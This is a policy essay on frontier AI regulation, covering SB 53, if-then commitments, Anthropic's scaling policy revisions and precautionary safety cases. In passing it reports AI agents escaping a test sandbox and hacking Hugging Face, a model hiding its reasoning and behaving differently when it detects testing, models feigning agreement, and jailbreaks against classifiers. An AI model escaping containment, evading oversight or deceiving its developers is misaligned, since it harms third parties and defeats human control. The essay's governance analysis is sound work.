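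Most of this is also on Casper and colleagues' list, but they would let governments require independent risk assessments, while the *Science* article discusses incentives for testing. The article warns against relying entirely on computing power or cost to decide whom a rule covers, whereas Casper and colleagues think such thresholds are good enough for process rules. The article also still emphasises marginal risk, while Casper and colleagues want rules that produce information even about threats nobody has identified yet.

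The California report took a similar position to the *Science* article, under the motto "trust but verify". Bommasani and colleagues recommended publishing safety information, checking it independently, protecting whistleblowers, and creating a system for reporting harm. They counted simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as observed harm. They pointed out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode.

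Some critics thought that commissioning the report was a delaying tactic. Stein and Harris (2025), in *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability*, compared the move to the methods of the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries and complained that the report did not substantively address developers' liability for harm. Harris had reviewed a draft of the report. They were right that liability would have to wait, but the legislature passed a disclosure law within three months.

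### What the new laws require

Newsom signed that law, Senate Bill 53, on 29 September 2025. The California governor's office (2025) called it responsive to the report's recommendations. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

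These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure their models and respond to incidents. They must also follow the framework (Mondaq, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers*) and justify any material change within 30 days. This makes a company's promises enforceable, but also gives it a reason to promise little.

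All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and large ones must include the results of their risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. This matters because the most capable models are often not yet available to the public.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the incidents that count, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer to evade safety controls. The statute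 counts such deception only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) defines a catastrophe as something like 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the leading developers it is a far smaller share.

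Whistleblowers can sue a developer that retaliates against them. But the law protects mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer on another team who discovers a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

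Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. She and the legislature agreed to bring the text closer to California's, but developers will have only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers.

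The European Union's rules are broader. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, with more time for models already on the market. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

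A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign it write a safety framework and send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. Much of each report never becomes public. Signatories also promise not to retaliate against workers who raise concerns about systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

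### California's first year

The clearest test of California's law came in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, with their usual safeguards off, when AI agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

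California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). So a law meant to produce evidence about dangerous AI did not require a report on the best-known case of it.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had taken part, and published a longer account in August. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an OpenAI team had noticed by late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. If the law had required a report then, the state could have asked questions roughly six weeks before the hack.

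State investigators later learned more than OpenAI had published. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state sued the company on 16 November and alleged that OpenAI had admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges in the complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents. If the two figures count the same kind of event, the public knew of at most about a third of them. No court has tested these allegations, and losing control of an agent does not mean that the agent attacked anyone. OpenAI said that the suit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

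The suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of unfair competition, so it rests on laws much older than SB 53. California also used OpenAI's own disclosures to make its case. Casper and colleagues expect documents to be used this way, but the practice could discourage openness as long as disclosure is voluntary. A rival that has published less gives the state less to use, and may conclude that it is safer to disclose little. Requiring all developers to disclose would remove that advantage.

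The first official annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. In early December 2026, nearly a year after the law took effect, the state had not made public whether developers had reported any incidents, or how many. New York's law had not yet taken effect, and under the EU's original timetable the Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models before August 2026.

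### Objections and replies

Information about a model's weaknesses could help people steal or misuse it. Casper and colleagues therefore propose publishing the documents with sensitive parts removed and giving governments the full versions. SB 53 similarly lets developers remove trade secrets and security details. The state's annual summaries will combine incidents and leave out names, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). This protects companies from attackers but prevents customers and researchers from learning which developer had the incidents, so the public still depends on officials to notice a bad record and act on it.

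Others expect such rules to produce paperwork but little insight. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that SB 53 would make developers spend time on "hypothetical risks" instead of demonstrable harms. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers had already promised to do much of what their list requires. That addresses the complaint about developers' time better than the complaint about usefulness, since a company can publish a long framework that tells readers little.

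Supporters of stricter rules doubt that anyone will check what developers write. SB 53 offers "no systematic way to verify compliance", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), so the state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. California began to respond in 2026, when Newsom signed one law that creates a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems and another that sets up a register of AI auditors. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma but agrees that California must strengthen its capacity for evaluation and get enough information about serious incidents.

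Lowering the threshold for reports would bring in more cases like the Hugging Face hack. It would also bring in more trivial reports, and the state would need people who could pick out the important ones. OpenAI itself asked for wider duties in August 2026. It wanted the law to require monitoring models for conduct that could compromise outsiders' data, during both training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

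Opponents also fear that light rules will lead to heavier ones. When Newsom signed SB 53, Collin McCune of Andreessen Horowitz said its biggest danger was the precedent it set for states to lead on AI regulation, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (2025). Casper and colleagues accept that regulation can gradually expand, but reply that process rules lead to stricter ones only if the resulting information persuades policymakers, and that a democracy should not protect itself from such information.

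California moved quickly towards stricter rules. In November 2026 Newsom released recommendations for state safety standards, compulsory independent testing, a power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, and limits on using AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations would also strengthen the process rules by giving developers 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident and by extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

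Alondra Nelson, one of the four experts who advised on the recommendations, had signed the 2024 call for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy. Supporters of evidence-first rules could cite this as policy following evidence, as they had intended. But Newsom acted after a series of hacks and amid public alarm, and SB 53 had not required anyone to report the first hack.

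## The case for deciding in advance: if-then commitments

In an if-then commitment, a developer or government promises in advance to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated capability or level of risk, whereas Newsom's advisers worked out their recommendations after the hacks of 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). These commitments are appealing because people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can make the same promise. Someone who thinks AI will soon help novices build weapons will expect the promise to trigger safeguards soon, while someone who thinks this will never happen will expect it to require little more than some testing. They still have to agree that the capability would be dangerous and that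 the safeguard would be worthwhile.

### The parts of a commitment

Karnofsky's main example starts from a threat model, an account of who might do harm and how. Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and fewer still want to. An AI model that advised as well as a human expert would give that knowledge to anyone who wanted it.

The commitment then needs a capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. He imagines a malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise, who has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. A model crosses the threshold if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

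Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, because the participants would have to make weapons. Researchers could ask volunteers to do the hardest steps in a laboratory with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. Developers mostly use quicker tests, such as biology questions, which are easier than the real task. If a model does badly on them even after testers have worked hard to bring out its full ability (elicitation), it is unlikely to be a good adviser, but a good score doesn't establish that a model is one. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer, so that the promised measures take effect when tests suggest that a model is near the threshold.

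Because of this threat, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both must not release or even keep the model, which in practice probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

Karnofsky doesn't think if-then commitments suit every risk. They work best against sudden, severe harms that people can prevent, and less well against harms that build up through many small incidents. They also require someone to have thought of the threat, although some safeguards, such as protecting models from theft, help against many threats at once.

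### What the companies promise

By mid-2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a frontier safety framework, a company policy built around such commitments. Sixteen companies had announced that they would write one by the 2025 AI summit in France, and had agreed that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

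Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, arranged its safeguards in AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now pairs each capability threshold with measures that Anthropic plans to take itself and measures that it recommends for the whole industry. One threshold, for example, covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. At that threshold, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 safeguards. It also recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic treats the recommendations as goals and does not promise to meet them unless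 other developers do too.

Under its original framework, OpenAI scored models from "low" to "critical" and could release only those that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. In April 2025 OpenAI reduced the scale to two thresholds. A model with "high" capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under the framework.

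Google DeepMind's 2024 framework named dangerous capabilities but left the company to choose safeguards case by case. In February 2025 the company added a recommended level of security for each threshold, and in September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. Another developer removed its threshold for AI's influence over people's beliefs that same year, so companies that accept if-then commitments can still disagree about which dangers deserve a threshold.

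Anthropic has published the fullest record of its revisions, which have gone in both directions:

| Date | Tightened | Loosened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic must argue that a model is far enough from each threshold; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Full tests at least every six months instead of three; fixed sixfold buffer dropped |
| May 2025 | None | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
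| February 2026 | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | No promise to pause whatever rivals do |
| April 2026 | A trust that oversees the company can demand outside review of risk reports | None |
| July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a report | Fully unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer because it could not measure one. Its first policy required tests to leave room for a sixfold increase in the effective computing used in training, which includes improvements in method. In its review of the first year, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed the tests in one area to establish this margin and could not predict it confidently with its techniques. It had also finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic elicitation techniques out of others. The company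 judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. But the buffer was the part of the policy meant to provide warning, and Anthropic has since replaced it with an informal estimate.

### The ASL-3 decision

Anthropic had to apply its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to inconclusive evidence when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The policy at the time allowed Anthropic to release a model that was sufficiently far from the thresholds, or one that had crossed a threshold if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place.

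*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for help with biological and other such weapons, but could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for every earlier model. In one small trial, people had written better plans for acquiring a biological weapon with the model than with the internet alone. Anthropic therefore turned on the ASL-3 safeguards as a provisional precaution while it continued to study the model. AI classifiers would check users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block dangerous ones, and tighter security would make the model harder to steal.

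Anthropic could act quickly because it had prepared. In October 2024 it had published a plan for these defences, including the classifiers, slower monitoring of conversations, and procedures for responding to jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its restrictions. Karnofsky had hoped commitments would serve as a schedule for this kind of work.

A rule that applies whenever a developer "cannot rule out" a danger reverses the usual burden of proof. When Lofgren opposed SB 1047, she expected those who wanted restrictions to prove the danger. Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was far enough from the threshold, and to apply the safeguards if it was unsure.

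The reversal also follows from the tests, which are easier than making a weapon. A model's failure on them is therefore reassuring, but its success proves little. As models improve, they do well on more of the tests, and developers lose their grounds for reassurance before they have any proof of danger. A policy of waiting for proof would mean taking no action during that period, which could last for several generations of models.

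Whether the reversal is sensible depends on how much the safeguard costs. Suppose, using invented figures, that a set of filters costs $50 million and would prevent an expected loss of $5 billion if a model has crossed the threshold. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis then favours the filters whenever the probability *p* that the model has crossed is above 1%, so a developer should want to be 99% sure that it has not before leaving them off. If the only available measure is a halt that would prevent the same loss but costs $2.5 billion, *p* has to exceed 50%. A company might therefore readily accept "cannot rule out" as a reason for filters but resist it as a reason to stop.

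The rule also needs a limit. Karnofsky writes that it will probably never be possible to rule out completely that a model has a dangerous capability, so a developer that followed the rule literally would apply every safeguard to every model. In practice, someone must decide how much doubt is enough to require safeguards, and Anthropic made that decision in May 2025.

### A threshold met by expectation

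In November 2026 Anthropic went further and acted on a forecast about future models. The forecast concerned a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which matters because fast enough progress could bring all the other dangerous capabilities before anyone has prepared for them.

Under its policy, Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company comes to "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress it would see without significant help from AI. If models' effective compute would normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the rate would mean two years' growth in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. The doubling counts only if it is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of it and likely that the trend would lead to still faster progress.

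On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

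A commitment that took effect only on observed acceleration would probably take effect late, because by the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is already finished. This is a good reason to let expected acceleration trigger the commitment too. Anthropic warned in its first filing, on 26 October, that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

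But a forecast is harder to check than a model. Outsiders could test Opus 4 themselves once Anthropic had released it. Zinner points out that the November filing does not specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had examined internal data for a review published that month, but Anthropic redacted its forecasts from the public version. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought the threshold already looked crossed.

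Meeting this threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to log all critical work on AI development and have AI search the logs for threats. It also plans to pursue ambitious security research, assess systematically how its models behave, and submit its risk reports to outside review. It promises to delay development only in certain competitive situations, and then until it can make a strong safety argument.

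On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, though not because the policy required it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and presented it as an experiment, not a permanent commitment, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

### Risks to address now and risks to defer

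In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept that developers must start work on severe risks before the evidence is clear, and that some of this work will prove unnecessary. To limit the waste, they focus now on risks that could plausibly arise from capabilities they can foresee. Risks that would require more distant capabilities can wait until researchers know more.

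Deferring a risk is safe only if the warning comes early enough to prepare. If a safeguard takes two years to develop and the first signs of danger appear one year ahead, the safeguard will be a year late. Shah and colleagues assume that AI will not make large jumps in general capability without large increases in inputs, such as computing power and research effort, so a deferred risk would be visible as it approached. But they recognise that AI may speed up its own development, and their assumption does not limit how quickly inputs can grow. If the pace of progress doubles, as Anthropic expects, an advance that would have taken two years takes one, and the time left to prepare also halves. Some risks that were reasonable to defer in 2025 may therefore need attention sooner than expected.

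### Thresholds that are vague or that move

Anthropic's revisions to its research threshold support the complaint that thresholds are vague. In February 2026 the company defined the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean doubling either the speed of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and in April the company clarified that it meant the speed of progress. In July it added that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and four months later it declared the threshold met.

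Karnofsky replies that nobody can write good thresholds without practice. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) recommends that companies release early versions and improve them, as they do with their products. This argument is persuasive as long as the dangerous capabilities are some way off. In his earlier article, Karnofsky acknowledged that commitments might not be ready in time if such capabilities arrived within a few years.

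Others would like to replace judgement with a number. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and welcomed shared measures, but saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a limit on loss alone could miss abilities they gain there. Pachocki's proposal also leaves open how developers would measure their understanding of a model, which may be harder than measuring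 its capabilities.

A clear threshold is still of little use if a company can change it when close to reaching it. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated that standard. Its stated reason was that the main danger was many people getting round the safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That may well be right, but a company under pressure to meet a deadline would also have had an incentive to find such a reason.

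On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed its research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it liked. It decided that its newest model had not crossed the threshold, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the pledge to stop training had been dropped.

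Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence written in a personal capacity, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. It also concedes that people could easily have thought the promises were binding. A commitment that its maker can withdraw does less to settle the response in advance, even if the maker said from the start that it could be withdrawn.

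*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that people writing if-then commitments in 2020 would have called for a halt once AI appeared to deceive its developers or feign agreement with their aims. Models have since done such things or come close, and development has continued. The essay calls on companies to honour the commitments they would have made in 2020.

A company's earlier thresholds are not always better than its revised ones, however. In 2023 Anthropic made a model's ability to copy itself and operate independently a trigger for stronger safeguards. A year later it decided that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not justify those safeguards, and made it a prompt for further tests instead. If companies had to explain a revision before testing the model it would apply to, outsiders could more easily tell whether they made it because they had learned something or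 because it was convenient.

### Companies as their own judges

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race while preparing to go public. Even an honest executive in that position might choose to go ahead when the call is close.

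Anthropic has added some checks. It must obtain an outside review when a report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and redactions would keep readers from judging the report's conclusions. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish its criticisms, apart from confidential details. A separate review, roughly once a year, examines whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, welcomes the greater transparency but observes that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

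### Rivals who promise nothing

Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for the February rewrite. It argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on leading models. Karnofsky had anticipated this problem in 2024 and suggested an escape clause that would release a company from its commitments if someone who had made no such commitments was close to building a more capable model. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a more limited clause, which lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

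Anthropic's current policy instead lists the situations in which it will delay. It will delay if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay until it has matched its competitors' precautions if there is strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can argue convincingly that their models are safe.

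Neither condition covers a close race against a careless rival, which is when a company has most reason to cut corners on safety. Anthropic says it may pause in such cases anyway, but that decision would rest on its judgement at the time, as it would without a commitment. If every developer's restraint depends on everyone else's, one careless company can free all the others from their commitments.

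GovAI's researchers nevertheless think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a promise it would not follow, but they worry that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are reasonable, and they suggest that voluntary promises are least dependable when keeping them would most disadvantage the company.

### Writing triggers into law

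Karnofsky never expected voluntary commitments to be enough. He hoped that companies would test the method, that standards bodies and auditors would refine it, and that governments could begin to write proven commitments into law after perhaps two years. A law would bind careless rivals in the same country and take the final decision away from the company.

California's SB 53 makes some commitments enforceable by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But Anthropic addresses the law's requirements in separate compliance documents, so the state cannot necessarily enforce the promises in the company's voluntary policy.

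Two years after Karnofsky's article, Amodei (2026) asks for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Under this proposal, a qualified agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators could block the training or release of a model that passed one without a matching improvement in safety. Developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for work on safety. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for itself (Parekh, 2026). The difference is consistent with a company accepting a long delay only when its rivals must accept it too.

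A country's laws would not bind developers abroad, so *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* proposes putting if-then commitments into a treaty. It argues that the most powerful countries, after signing, would have an interest in checking one another's compliance. Countries would first have to agree on the triggers and give inspectors enough access to tell when a developer had reached one.

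Amodei's essay leaves the threshold values to an agency such as the American testing centre, whose small budget and lack of a permanent leader would make them difficult to set.

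## The case for precaution: developers must show safety first

A precautionary rule bars a developer from going ahead until it has shown that its model is acceptably safe, whereas an if-then commitment lets it go ahead until tests or forecasts suggest that the model is near a threshold. Anthropic accepted a mild version of the precautionary rule in 2025, when it applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a model because it could no longer rule out a danger, but it still released the model. Supporters of precaution would stop a release because of the same doubt, and some would stop training too.

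### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle comes from environmental law. Governments adopted its best-known weak form at the 1992 Earth Summit, as Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration*. Under that principle, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as ..." cost-effective measures to prevent it. People can still disagree about whether a measure is cost-effective, so Lofgren could have accepted Principle 15 and still opposed SB 1047.

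The strong form of precaution puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to do the risky thing. In the *World Charter for Nature* (1982), the UN General Assembly declared that "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". Drug regulation works similarly. American drug makers have had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug since 1938, after a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people, and the drug stays off the market if that evidence is inconclusive.

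### Why frontier AI might qualify

Societies usually learn to manage a technology by having accidents and correcting the cause. This works when an accident leaves enough people and institutions unharmed to make the correction. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that escaped human control might not leave enough. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* adds that developers need enough time for safety work at each stage to make the next generation of systems safe, even if AI does most of the research.

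The people exposed to such risks also did not choose them. Someone who has never used a chatbot could die in an engineered pandemic as easily as an AI company's shareholders, who stood to profit. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. That makes it hard to argue that the public has tacitly consented, although a poll is not a vote. People in other countries have even less say over what American companies build.

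Small risks also add up. Suppose, with invented figures, that each frontier release carries a 0.1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe and that developers make 20 such releases a year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. A regulator that judged each release separately might approve all 200, because no single one would look reckless. Someone therefore has to decide how much total risk is acceptable before anyone can say how safe one model must be.

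### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong form of the principle, taken literally, forbids everything. It prohibits any step that nobody has shown to be safe, but declining to take the step also has consequences, and usually nobody has shown that those are safe either. A regulator who keeps a drug off the market protects patients from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease it treats. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

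The June order against Anthropic had this problem. A few partners had access to Mythos 5 and used it to defend computer systems. When Anthropic switched it off, they lost access too, and no one had shown that leaving them without it was safe.

The usual reply is to reserve precaution for harms that are both catastrophic and irreversible. Sunstein himself defended such a principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), partly because it can be worth giving something up to keep options open until more is known. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner set out narrower conditions in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), borrowing from John Rawls. In his view, it is reasonable to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome if we have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond the minimum that option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives.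 The threat must also be realistic, because otherwise people could invent a disaster to block anything.

Frontier AI arguably meets most of these conditions. Experts' estimates of extinction risk differ too widely to count as reliable, and extinction is unacceptable. Whether it meets the condition about gains is much more doubtful. A healthy person in a rich country may be content to wait for better AI, but someone with an incurable disease has much to gain from it.

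The narrower principle also fails to settle the matter if holding back could itself be catastrophic. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Dario Amodei gives such a reason for refusing to pause: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If either choice could lead to disaster, we have to compare the likelihoods after all. Precaution therefore supports a temporary delay better than a permanent ban, because people can still build the model later if the delay turns out to have been unnecessary. Some losses during the delay will still be permanent, such as the deaths of patients who could not wait.

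### How a developer would prove safety

In several dangerous industries, companies meet the burden of proof with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on one, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988. The operator chooses how to argue for safety, and the regulator looks for flaws in the argument. This approach suits a fast-changing technology because the regulator does not have to write detailed rules for each new design.

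*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments an AI developer could use to show that a model is safe. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that existing controls would stop it. If neither argument works, the developer could argue that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause one, or rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned credibility as advisers.

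Anthropic's public statements about Fable 5 contain enough material for a small safety case about hacking. The safety case's claim is that releasing the model publicly will not significantly increase the harm from cyberattacks.

| Supporting argument | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards block most dangerous requests | Company, government and outside testers attacked them for thousands of hours in total | Criminals have more time and people than the testers had |
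| Known jailbreaks give attackers little help | Weaker public models could find the same flaws | Another jailbreak may unlock more |
| Nobody can unlock the model's full range of hacking skills | No tester had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June 2026 | Someone finds one |
| Anthropic would detect and stop abuse | It monitors use and keeps customer data for 30 days | An attacker does the damage first |

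The third argument is the weakest. Its evidence is that a search found no universal jailbreaks, but the search could have missed some, and Anthropic itself thinks people will probably find them eventually. Once someone does, the first two arguments fail as well, and the claim depends entirely on how quickly the company notices. To repair the case, Anthropic could hire testers to stage realistic attacks with a universal jailbreak and measure how long its staff take to stop them.

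A high block rate would not be enough to show safety. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that a new classifier, trained after the June order, blocks one reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases. If it blocked exactly 99% and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. That may be true, but it is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

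This small case covers only people who misuse the model for hacking. A complete case would also have to cover biological weapons, other kinds of misuse, and the possibility that the model acts against its developer's wishes. Developers of earlier models could answer that last worry by arguing that the models were too weak to do much damage. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that developers of the most capable models can no longer argue this.

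Developers must then argue that they can control the model or trust it, and either argument requires knowing how the model behaves when it has a real opportunity to do harm. According to Rodriguez, testers found that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour might not carry over to real use. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. Under a precautionary rule, that finding would have prevented the release.

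If nobody can write a complete safety case for the most capable models, a law requiring one would effectively ban those models until the science improves. Regulators could accept incomplete cases instead, but they would then have to decide how much doubt to tolerate. Companies now make that decision themselves, with a financial stake that regulators would not have.

Regulators would also have to guard against safety cases that nobody takes seriously. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades. Zvi Mowshowitz has a similar worry about AI companies' risk reports. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports requiring the reports and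 having independent auditors check them, but does not see how to specify a report that a determined company could not game.

### The June order as precaution

The US government has come closest to blocking a release with its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order was technically a recall, because Anthropic had released both models three days earlier, on 9 June. Anthropic had tested Fable 5 with the government before releasing it, and a source familiar with the matter told Axios that officials had approved the release (Demir, 2026, *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*). Officials contacted the company at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models. The formal letter followed that afternoon.

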